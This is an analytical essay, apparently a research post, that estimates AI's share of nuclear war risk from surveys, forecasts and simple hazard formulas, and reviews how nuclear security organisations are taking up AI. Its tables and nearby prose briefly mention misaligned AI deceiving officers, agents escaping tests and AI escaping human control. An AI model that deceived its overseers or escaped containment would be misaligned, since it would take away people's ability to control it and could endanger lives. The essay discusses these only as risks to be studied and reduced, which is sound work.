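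Few of the experts came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East, so we can learn little from the survey about what Russian or Chinese specialists think. The participants specialized in nuclear policy rather than AI, and they answered a year before the release of GPT-5. The survey is good evidence that most of them already saw AI in command systems as a real danger in 2024, but we can't use it to estimate the size of that danger with much confidence.

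### Forecasts about the years after AGI

Some forecasters on Metaculus have considered a more advanced kind of AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI). In July 2024 the user will_aldred (2024) asked *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, which covers the period that may matter most for retaliatory forces. The forecast was 30% in October 2025, from 34 forecasters. The forecast for another Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?*, was 10% in November 2024, from 36 forecasters, and had fallen to 8% by October 2025.

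Deterrence could fail without a nuclear war. One state might become able to disarm all the others but never do it, or missile defences might become good enough to make nuclear threats empty. The two forecasts suggest that the forecasters had such outcomes in mind. Even if every world war within five years of AGI involved a failure of deterrence, those wars would account for only 8 of the 30 percentage points. At least 22 points, or nearly three quarters, would have to come from futures where deterrence fails but no world war happens in that period.

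That comparison assumes that the people answering the two questions held similar views, which may not be true of such small groups. They were also not asked how likely the same events would be over five years without AGI. An 8% chance of a world war in five years is high, but forecasters worried about Taiwan and Ukraine might give a similar figure for any five years in the near future. AI would account for a quarter of the risk of world war in those years if their estimate without AGI were 6%, and three quarters if it were 2%.

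Another Metaculus question, listed beside will_aldred's, asks when the first offensive nuclear detonation will occur if there is one by 2100. In October 2025, the median forecast among 23 forecasters was November 2035. If the yearly risk were small and constant, the median would be around 2062, halfway through the period. A constant risk would have to be about 7% a year to produce a median of 2035, and that would make a detonation before 2100 almost certain. The forecasters therefore seem to think the risk is concentrated in the next decade or two.

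The date is only three years after the median that Metaculus forecasters later gave for the first general AI system, but this doesn't show that they expect AI to be the cause. The end of arms control and present rivalries would also be reasons to expect an early date. A single offensive detonation is a much lower threshold than a nuclear catastrophe.

### Direct estimates of AI's share

The closest thing to an estimate of AI's share of nuclear war risk is Owen Cotton-Barratt's guess that AI may account for most of the risk over the next 30 years or so. He calls this a weak guess, says he has no great basis for thinking about the question quantitatively, and has not published a calculation behind it.

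His guess that AI accounts for more than half of the risk is compatible with the experts' answers about the AI policy. If he is right, a policy that cut the total risk by 20%, as the experts estimated, would remove less than 40% of AI's contribution, which is plausible for a policy limited to the command systems of five states. The superforecasters' estimate of 7% would mean that the policy removes less than 14% of AI's contribution. That would make sense if most of the danger came from preventive war or threats to retaliatory forces, but not if it came mainly from errors in warning systems.

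A survey could ask about the share more directly by having each respondent estimate the chance of the same nuclear catastrophe by 2100 twice, once with AI advancing as they expect and once with AI staying at its present level. Researchers would then calculate each person's share and take the median, since dividing one group median by another can mislead. Further questions about AI's harmful effects alone would separate the gross share from the net effect.

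Incoherent forecasts could still distort the answers. Williams and colleagues dropped fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed for incoherence, but those came from 50 of their 151 respondents. Such errors would matter more in this survey, because AI's share is so sensitive to the estimate of the risk without advanced AI. The survey would also need specialists in both nuclear forces and AI, because the answer depends as much on how quickly AI improves as on how well deterrence holds.

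## When the risk is highest and what share follows

AI's share of nuclear risk depends on how much AI raises the yearly chance of nuclear war and for how many years. As an illustration rather than a forecast, if AI tripled that chance for ten years and had no effect after that, it would account for about 21% of the risk between now and 2100. If AI raised the chance tenfold over the same ten years, its share would be 55%. Several writers expect the danger to be greatest shortly before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the military balance as much as the industrial revolution did, but probably faster. The case for some increase in that period is stronger than the case for a sharp peak.

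### Why the risk might peak

In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Cotton-Barratt expects the risk to rise as the world approaches and passes through a period of very fast AI progress. Governments might have too little time to adapt. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The superpowers took decades to develop their procedures for managing nuclear risk, and nobody has equivalent procedures for AI more advanced than people. A race would also leave states less time to calm crises and negotiate limits (*Against racing to AGI*).

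Uncertainty about rivals' AI adds to the danger. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba under similar uncertainty. AI may be harder to judge than the weapons of that time because, as Rendall and colleagues note, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks, so both sides could expect to win.

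The Cold War comparison gives only modest support for a peak in risk. Superpower crises became less frequent after 1962, but both countries also set up a hotline and built forces better able to survive an attack, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from better knowledge of each other's capabilities.

Confusion could last indefinitely, but a weaker state's incentive for preventive war ends once its rival is too strong to stop, and is greatest just before then. Frelinger and Mueller blame the danger of an all-out race on the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It is uncertain whether that advantage would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that bring temporary gains from those that reinforce themselves. If the weaker state expected to catch up within two years through copying or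 espionage, it would have good reason to wait.

If the dangers also arrive before trusted protective tools, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the risk would rise first and fall later.

### Why there might be no sharp peak

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields. Engineers would still have to test discoveries and manufacture products, and some problems, including strategic decisions, have too many interacting causes for intelligence alone to solve quickly. On this view, a rival would never face a single moment when it had to strike or lose. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage.

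The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes a similar view of AI as a "normal technology", which institutions absorb slowly and unevenly, as they did steam and electricity. It contrasts this with the view that today's systems may be early versions of much more autonomous ones that could escape human control. The first view would suggest a small increase in nuclear risk over several decades, and the second a large increase over a few years.

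Nuclear deterrence may also survive the transition. Fearon argues that no AI, however intelligent, could predict where a general would attack if the choice depended on a coin toss, or test a first strike on real weapons. Even if missile defences became perfect, a threatened state could hide small nuclear devices in its enemy's cities, perhaps by using drug-smuggling routes. This would be a frightening way to preserve deterrence, since the enemy might find one of the devices during a crisis. Fearon accepts that trying to restore a threatened deterrent would also be dangerous, and that faster AI progress would make panic more likely. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that risk would reach a high peak than to doubt that it would rise at all.

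Leaders may be cautious too. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity. But they add that a state might still risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in 1962, especially if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Disbelief is a poor safeguard because a dramatic demonstration could end it within weeks, when leaders would have the least time to think.

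### Danger that outlasts the transition

The risk could stay higher for decades after the transition if new weapons favoured attackers, or if more states had acquired nuclear weapons in response to AI. Fearon expects AGI to give more people access to weapons of mass destruction, possibly including nuclear ones, and this would continue after the race ended. Mazarr thinks the main danger may be a growing number of separate threats from AI, such as attacks by terrorists or systems that escape control, rather than one sudden shift in power.

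Rendall and colleagues also call it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. This follows if the yearly risk never falls much. But at 0.25% a year, the rate implied by the median expert's forecast in the 2024 survey, the chance of a failure would take about 280 years to reach 50%.

### Calculating the share

A probability of nuclear war means little without a time period. *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains that a yearly chance of 0.1% comes to about 1% over ten years and roughly 10% over a century.

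Let $h$ be the hazard without advanced AI, meaning the chance of nuclear war per year given that none has happened yet. If $h$ is small and constant, the risk over $N$ years is about $hN$. Now suppose AI multiplies the hazard by $m$ for $T$ of those years. The total becomes

$$h(N-T) + hmT = h\,[N + (m-1)T]$$

AI has added $h(m-1)T$. Dividing this by the total gives its share:

$$S = \frac{(m-1)T}{N + (m-1)T}$$

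The hazard $h$ cancels out, so people who disagree about how likely nuclear war is can still agree on AI's share of the risk. If AI multiplies the hazard by $m$ for $T$ years, it adds as much risk as $(m-1)T$ ordinary years. There are 74 years from 2027 to 2100. If AI triples the hazard for ten of them, it adds 20 ordinary years of risk, and its share is 20/94, or 21%. If it multiplies the hazard by ten for ten years, it adds 90, and its share is 90/164, or 55%. If it doubles the hazard for all 74 years, it adds 74, and its share is half.

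| AI multiplies the hazard by | For 10 of the next 30 years | For 10 of 74 years | For 30 of 74 years | For the whole period, whatever its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 14% | 6% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 29% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 21% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 57% | 35% | 62% | 80% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 78% | 90% |

AI accounts for most of the risk only if it more than doubles the average hazard over the whole period, that is, if $(m-1)T > N$. A ten-year rise would have to be more than 8.4-fold to meet this condition for the years to 2100, but only more than fourfold for the next 30 years. Cotton-Barratt's weak guess that AI may account for most of the risk over about 30 years therefore doesn't require extreme assumptions. A fivefold rise for ten years would give AI 57% of the risk over 30 years, but only 35% of the risk to 2100.

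Kreps wants AI progress to be fast and open so that the ambiguous period is short. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the same volume, thinks speed itself makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and makes international crises likely. In terms of the formula, Kreps hopes to reduce $T$, and Brundage fears that this would raise $m$. If slow progress tripled the hazard for 20 years, it would add the equivalent of 40 ordinary years of risk. Cutting the period to ten years would lower that added risk only if the multiplier stayed below five. There is no evidence on whether it would. Kreps's proposal also assumes that governments can observe enough of each other's progress, which critics of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doubt.

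### High, uneven and changing hazards

The simple formula overstates AI's share if the hazard is high, because some of the wars it attributes to AI would come after a war that happened anyway. A more exact version is

$$S = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-hN}}{1 - e^{-h[N + (m-1)T]}}$$

If the risk of nuclear war without advanced AI is 0.25% a year, a tenfold rise for ten years makes AI's share of the total risk 50% instead of 55%. Carl Lundgren estimated a much higher risk by combining the chances of nuclear war starting from an international crisis, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war. He put the chance of nuclear war over the past 66 years at more than 50%, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1% a year. At that rate, the same tenfold rise would make AI's share 35%, because a nuclear war by 2100 would be more likely than not even without advanced AI.

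The danger is also spread unevenly over time. *CMC at 60* (Hellman 2022) reports very different estimates from American participants in the Cuban Missile Crisis of the chance that it would lead to war. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, put it at one in 100. President Kennedy, as his speechwriter remembered it, put it between one in three and even. Bundy's figure equals about four years of risk at 0.25% a year, and Kennedy's lower figure equals about 160 years. The comparison is rough because the 0.25% covers only nuclear catastrophes that kill more than 10 million people, but it shows that one severe crisis could contain more risk than the rest of the century. A tripling of the hazard for ten years could therefore mean one month of extreme danger and many years in which nothing unusual happened.

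The hazard without advanced AI could also change over time, and the same multiplier from AI would add much more risk when relations between states are already bad. Suppose the hazard without advanced AI will be three times as high in the next ten years as later, perhaps because of Taiwan or the end of arms control. The risk to 2100 without advanced AI would then equal the risk from 94 of the later years. If AI tripled the hazard in those first ten years, it would add the equivalent of 60 later years, and its share of the total would be 39%. If it tripled the hazard for ten later years instead, it would add 20, and its share would be 18%.

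### A tenfold rise or a tenfold fall

Cotton-Barratt starts by assuming that a tenfold rise and a tenfold fall in risk are equally likely, which makes the average risk (10 + 0.1)/2, or 5.05 times the original. The average rises because a tenfold rise adds 900% of the original risk, while a tenfold fall removes only 90%. It would fall only if the chance of a tenfold rise were below one in 11. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would make nuclear war ten times less likely, and gave the other 10% to a tenfold rise, would still expect an average risk 9% higher than the original.

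If the effect lasted ten years, AI would on average add as much risk as 40.5 ordinary years, and its share of the risk to 2100 would be 35%. The share calculated separately for each case is 55% in the dangerous case and minus 14% in the safe case, which average 21%. The 35% figure is better because most of the risk is in the dangerous case, and averaging the shares weights the two cases equally.

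However, the result depends heavily on the size of the factors. If AI were equally likely to double the risk or halve it, the average multiplier would be only 1.25, and ten years at that level would make AI's share of the risk to 2100 about 3%. If it were equally likely to raise the risk by 90% or cut it by 90%, the average wouldn't change at all. The argument shows that great uncertainty about AI's effects is bad news if very large increases in risk are possible, but not that they are possible, so Cotton-Barratt goes on to examine the causes of war.

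### If AI later makes nuclear war less likely

AI could raise the risk for a while and still lower it over the century. Suppose it triples the annual risk for ten years, and then better verification, fewer false alarms and other protective effects bring it down to half its original level for the next 64. The total is equivalent to 62 years at the original level (30 + 32), which is 16% less than the original 74.

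The early danger would still matter. AI's gross share, calculated as if it did only harm, stays at 21%, but the 20 extra years of risk make up 32% of the 62 that remain. A government that could prevent the early rise and keep the later protection would therefore reduce the remaining risk by almost a third.

The next table shows how the total risk to 2100 changes with what happens after the first ten years.

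| Hazard in the later 64 years | Total after an early tripling | Total after an early tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the original | 70% higher | 165% higher |
| Same as the original | 27% higher | 122% higher |
| Half the original | 16% lower | 78% higher |
| Zero | 59% lower | 35% higher |

If advanced AI triples the annual risk of nuclear war for the first ten years, a later reduction of about 31% would bring the total back to what it would have been without advanced AI. If the risk rises tenfold, no later reduction can do this, because those ten years alone contain more risk than the whole period would have had otherwise. A smaller annual increase can add more risk in total if it lasts. A 50% increase throughout the later years would add as much risk as 32 ordinary years, compared with 20 for the early tripling.

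### Combining the channels

Nobody has published a credible estimate of how much each channel would raise the hazard, and guessing a number for each would make the total look more precise than it is. But we can say how they would combine.

Let $w_i$ be the part of the original hazard that comes from one route to nuclear war, such as false alarms, and $m_i$ the factor by which AI multiplies that route. Let $a$ be the hazard from routes that hardly exist without advanced AI, measured relative to the original total. Then

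$$m = \sum_i w_i m_i + a$$

If false alarms made up 20% of the original hazard and AI made them ten times as dangerous, the total hazard would be 2.8 times the original (0.8 + 0.2 × 10). If they made up only 2%, it would be 1.18 times the original. An alarming result about one channel can therefore mean little for the total risk if that channel was a small part of it to begin with. The table shows where each channel enters the calculation. The timings are rough judgements.

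| Channel | Effect on the hazard | When it would probably matter most |
|---|---|---|
| AI in warning and command systems | Changes the chance that an alarm leads to a launch, in either direction | Soon after armed forces adopt a system |
| Threats to retaliatory forces | Makes a first strike more tempting and leaders quicker to launch | While attackers improve faster than defenders adapt |
| New nuclear postures and new nuclear states | Raises the hazard from several routes at once | For decades after the change |
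| Faster escalation and AI advice | Changes the chance that a crisis or conventional war turns nuclear | In any crisis or war |
| Shifts in national power | Adds preventive wars | Before a rival's lead seems decisive |
| Strikes on AI projects | Adds a route that hardly exists today | When leaders think a rival is close to AGI |
| Misaligned AI | Adds a route that hardly exists today | Once very capable systems are in use |

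These effects add up if they belong to separate routes, but multiply if they act on different steps of the same route. During a crisis, officials are more likely to believe a false alarm, according to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Suppose AI made crises 50% more frequent and doubled the chance that a false alarm in a crisis led to a launch. The hazard from false alarms in crises would triple (1.5 × 2). If better software instead halved that chance, the hazard would fall by a quarter despite the extra crises.

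The Federation of American Scientists uses a similar rule, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and warns that AI may affect all three. A 50% increase in each would multiply the risk by about 3.4. But the consequences of a war don't affect how likely it is, so this figure would overstate the change in the hazard of war. Worse consequences would raise the hazard of a nuclear catastrophe only if they pushed more wars past the threshold of 10 million deaths.

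Channels can also overlap. A state might adopt launch on warning because it fears that AI can track its missiles, and a faulty AI warning system might then cause a mistaken launch. Adding the resulting war to the totals for retaliatory forces, nuclear posture and warning systems would count it three times. It should be counted once, under a single route to war, with the other channels treated as changes to the steps along that route.

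Correlation matters because fast AI progress could worsen several channels at once. Suppose two steps on one route are each equally likely to stay as they are or to become three times as dangerous, for an average multiplier of 2 each. If they vary independently, the average multiplier for the route is 4. If fast progress would triple both and slow progress would change neither, the average is 5, because the route is equally likely to become nine times as dangerous or to stay as it is. The effects of separate routes add, so correlation between them doesn't change the average, but it makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

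Fast progress might also shorten the dangerous period, and this can matter even more. Suppose AI is equally likely to raise the hazard tenfold for two years or double it for 20 years. AI would then add the equivalent of 18 or 20 ordinary years of risk, an average of 19, which is about 20% of the risk to 2100. But someone who averaged the multiplier and the length separately would get 6 and 11 years, and would conclude that AI adds 55 ordinary years of risk.

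## Whether nuclear security is becoming part of AI risk reduction

Several leading nuclear organisations have taken up AI since 2024, but most work on preventing nuclear war is not becoming a branch of AI risk reduction. The two fields increasingly share one specialty, the testing and control of AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). Much of the older work, such as setting up hotlines, would still be useful if AI stopped improving. (Nuclear security here means preventing nuclear war. Many specialists use the term more narrowly, for protecting nuclear material and facilities from thieves and saboteurs.)

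### New programmes since 2024

The Federation of American Scientists, which scientists founded in 1945 in response to the atomic bomb, began an 18-month project on AI in September 2024 with a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). Daniel Correa, the federation's chief executive, said its founders created it to respond to how new technology changes the world. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was more worried about AI itself and warned of devastating misuse and accidents as AI systems become more powerful.

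The project covered biology, cyberattacks and military autonomy as well as nuclear weapons. When it ended in May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) listed six reports on separate topics, two of them about nuclear weapons. The federation and the British American Security Information Council have also started a two-year study of whether new technology can track mobile missiles and submarines. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, is paying $500,000 for it (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $500k Grant On Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, 2025).

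The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a workshop on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in April 2025. In December it announced an executive committee and four working groups, with money from the foundation Longview Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Philip Reiner, said that AI was advancing faster than the Pentagon's process for buying technology, and that testing standards had not kept up. The institute's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) adds that no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in military systems.

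The institute has also moved into general AI risk. It surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about advanced AI, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues report in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that most respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

The Arms Control Association published a brief on AI and strategic stability, *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, in November 2024 and is now working with two partners on more specific safeguards. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* explains that the nuclear policy community has concentrated on keeping a human in the loop, which can't prevent every kind of accident. The partners plan to list measures, try them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the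 measures would work there.

Open Nuclear Network's work on AI appears smaller. One of the six policies in its survey with the Forecasting Research Institute concerned AI, and in May 2025 two of its staff led a forecasting session on AI and nuclear risk for about 50 people (*ONN leads forecasting workshop on AI and nuclear nexus at EAGxPrague*). The doctors' disarmament group IPPNW also set up a working group on AI and the nuclear threat in October 2025. In July 2026, more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and others met in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war (European Leadership Network, *Beyond the Rome Declaration*).

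### Older work with a new justification

Some of this activity continues earlier work. The 2025 report by Su and colleagues, which the German foreign ministry funded, builds on studies of AI and nuclear risk that SIPRI published in 2019 and 2020. At the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, Jill Hruby started *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* during a fellowship in 2018 and 2019, and wrote it with M. Nina Miller. They recommended a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapon systems until people understand the technology better. The organisation returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on new interviews with experts.

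The organisation's campaign for fail-safe reviews is different because it is older work whose justification has changed. In these reviews, a state searches its nuclear systems for ways a weapon could be used by accident or without permission. Remedies include coded locks and a rule that no one person can launch or detonate a weapon. The organisation and its partners have promoted the reviews since March 2020, and the organisation worked with Congress to require an American one, which finished in 2024. In 2023 it cited cyber threats as a reason for the reviews. By 2026 it was calling for "AI-informed" reviews, according to *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

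Citing AI risk as a new reason for nuclear security work can change the work itself. Reviewers who used to check locks and procedures would have to learn how a model behaves when someone corrupts its data. AI has changed the review if they hire people who can test this, but not if they only mention AI in the introduction.

Kimball's proposals at the Arms Control Association combine AI safeguards with traditional arms control. He wants states to build automatic barriers into command systems against AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation, and wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations. He also wants states to declare that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, and to negotiate new limits on arsenals. Arms-control groups were asking for measures like the last two long before today's AI.

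### Why AI's share does not settle the question

Even if AI accounted for most of the risk of nuclear war, the best ways to reduce that risk might have nothing to do with AI. A secure hotline can help leaders clear up a false alarm whether it came from an AI system or a faulty computer chip, and giving up launch on warning would give them more time in both cases. Measures aimed only at AI would leave some other risks in place. A rule about AI in nuclear command, control and communications would not have prevented the false alarm of 1979, and limits on a race to AGI would do little to reduce the risk of a nuclear war over Kashmir.

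Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 6%, and two of those six percentage points come from AI. A hotline that reduced every part of the risk by a fifth would remove 1.2 points, while a rule that removed half of AI's contribution would remove one point. If AI's contribution were four points instead of two, for a total of 8%, the hotline would remove 1.6 points and the rule would remove two. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

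More generally, let $S$ be the part of the risk that comes from AI, $e$ the fraction of that part which an AI measure removes, and $n$ the fraction of the whole risk that a general measure removes. The AI measure removes more risk if

$$S > \frac{n}{e}$$

In the example this threshold is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the two measures cost the same, an AI share above that favours the AI measure. But the hotline also becomes more valuable as AI adds to the risk. It would remove 0.8 points if AI contributed nothing, and 1.6 points if AI contributed four points. AI can therefore be a good reason to spend more on traditional nuclear work.

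Measures to prevent nuclear war don't reduce every cause equally. A hotline would do little to stop a state from attacking out of fear that its rival will grow stronger, since talking doesn't make the rival's promises enforceable. It could also become less useful if leaders suspected that the voice on the line was fake. Still, the nuclear experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected a secure crisis network to reduce risk slightly more than limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications.

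It helps to start with the danger, such as a president having too little time to decide how to respond to an attack, rather than with AI. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that governments compare AI with changes in doctrine, organisation or simpler technology before they adopt it. If better software or a policy of waiting out an attack could each give a president ten more minutes, people who specialise only in AI couldn't tell which was safer.

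### Which expertise the work needs

The table sorts the main kinds of work by the knowledge they require. The boundaries are rough, and many of these tasks also need diplomats, engineers or lawyers.

| Work | Expertise needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis channels between India and Pakistan | Nuclear | They depend mostly on diplomacy and contacts between armed forces |
| Estimating how much bomb material China has | Nuclear | AI may help sort the evidence, but only as a tool |
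| Plans for stopping a war after the first nuclear explosion | Nuclear | Leaders face similar choices however the war began |
| Making AI systems do what their developers intend | AI | The methods are the same outside nuclear work |
| Keeping AI agents from escaping tests | AI | The developer has to contain the agent wherever it might go |
| Testing AI for warning systems or advice to leaders | Both | Testers need to know how models fail and what officers do in a crisis |
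| Judging whether AI can find submarines and mobile missiles | Both | The answer depends on software, sensors and how the forces hide |
| Fail-safe reviews | Nuclear, and AI once a network uses it | Old faults remain alongside new ones |
| Limits on a race to AGI | Both | AI specialists have to define the limit, and nuclear specialists can judge whether it would reassure a rival |

AI safety work alone could block only a few routes to nuclear catastrophe, such as a misaligned AI deceiving officers or an agent breaking into a military network. Even in those cases, independent sensors and a working hotline would provide a second line of defence. Most tasks that address AI's role in nuclear war require knowledge of both AI safety and nuclear security.

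Nuclear experience can mislead people about how to limit AGI. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment compares computing power with nuclear material. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and inspectors have a standard for how much of either is significant. Nobody has an equally clear figure for how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because data and training methods matter too. Private companies also own much of the computing power, whereas states have always controlled the material in weapons programmes.

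Other lessons transfer better. The United States has a programme for vetting everyone who works with its nuclear weapons, and Panda suggests extending it to deal with AI in command systems. He cites cases in which people's behaviour changed after they used AI.

### The case for working together

Kimball argues that people can no longer understand or govern the dangers of AI and nuclear war "in isolation". The best evidence is what participants in the roundtable called a translation problem. Policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and developers often don't know how nuclear forces operate or how leaders make decisions in a crisis, so neither group could design a good test of an AI warning system by itself.

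AI models can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one, so a general certificate of quality would be of little use to a nuclear commander. The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing each use separately, including how well officers and the software work together. Much of this testing would have to happen on secret or isolated systems, which makes it hard to bring in outside AI specialists.

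Nuclear officials also depend on private companies in a way they didn't when governments built the bomb. A developer and its military customer can disagree about an AI system's safeguards, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in early 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) recommends permanent channels between AI developers and the people who protect nuclear material and facilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supported the report, so the recommendation isn't entirely independent of the companies. It is still sensible, because facility operators would want to know quickly about a model that could help someone break in.

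The case for joint work on NC3 is stronger now because the United States is still modernising its network, so designers can decide where to keep AI out. Those decisions would be harder to change once other parts of the network relied on them.

### Loss of focus and the influence of funders

Working together could also draw attention away from dangers that don't involve AI, such as China's growing arsenal and India and Pakistan's need for better ways to communicate in a crisis. Staff working on language models have less time for these problems. None of the organisations appears to publish how many of its staff work on AI and nuclear weapons, so outsiders can't measure how much staff time has shifted.

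Even work on AI may focus on the wrong topics. In AI Frontiers, Singer lists foundations, government departments and Anthropic among the funders of research on autonomous launch, a topic he thinks gets too much attention. He would rather regulate weapons that shorten leaders' decision time, improve defences and teach leaders what AI can do. These proposals also respond to AI, so his argument supports better priorities rather than separating nuclear security from AI risk reduction.

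The suspicion that nuclear organisations shift their work to suit funders has some basis. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest private funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave after a final $30 million project. Toma (2022) estimated that this would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, even after new funders arrived. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy in 2024 that the withdrawal was disruptive (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*). Organisations short of money would find it hard to refuse funding for other work, and *Research project idea*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that donors could pay established nuclear organisations to work on AI or biosecurity, because much of the expertise overlaps.

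Recent nuclear security grants don't show a wholesale move to AI. In January 2026 the Carnegie Corporation gave $8.2 million to 20 organisations. Only one grant, about 5% of the money, was explicitly for work on AI. It gave the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to bring nuclear policy and AI specialists closer together. A second grant funds a simulation platform that tests ways to calm a crisis and uses AI only as a tool (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers*, 2026). Some of the broader grants may also pay for research on AI, and the corporation separately funds Firebreaks and the study of mobile missiles and submarines.

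Eight of the 20 grants came through a group of funders that includes Longview and Open Nuclear Network's parent organisation. The group received nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects, none of which has AI in its title. Their subjects include crisis channels, nuclear weapons in space and the effects of nuclear war (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). With so little money for so many applicants, an AI project in this competition would displace a traditional one. An AI project funded by an AI donor such as the Future of Life Institute might not, because that money might never have gone to traditional nuclear work.

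Funding therefore seems to explain the size and timing of the new programmes better than it explains the interest in AI. SIPRI and the Nuclear Threat Initiative were studying the subject before MacArthur announced its departure. Funders may also be right that AI deserves more attention.

Nonprofits are only a small part of the field. Founders Pledge estimated that philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear security between 2014 and 2020. 80,000 Hours has guessed that total spending is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, which would put philanthropy's share at roughly 0.5% to 5%. A shift in think tanks' priorities is therefore poor evidence of what governments are doing.

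### Nuclear work as a hedge against AI

Some people who study global catastrophes argue that many AI disasters would kill people through something else, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war would then be a hedge in case AI safety efforts fail. For example, if the chance of an AI catastrophe were 3%, and a third of these catastrophes involved nuclear war, nuclear measures that prevented a fifth of those wars could lower that chance by 0.2 percentage points, even with no progress on AI safety.

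Nuclear security works best as a hedge against accidents and panic. If a state attacks because it misreads a rival's AI project, a working hotline or a less hasty launch policy could save millions of people. It works much less well against an AI system with harmful goals, because a system that couldn't use nuclear weapons might cause a catastrophe with a pathogen instead.

This argument can also lead to counting the same benefit twice, because estimates of nuclear risk may already include wars caused by AI. The argument is therefore most useful to donors who care mainly about AI and would otherwise ignore nuclear weapons.

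A donor could accept all of this and still leave the nuclear work to nuclear specialists. Their work would be worth little as a hedge if they switched from crisis channels and arms control to AI safety, because both fields would then depend on the same efforts.
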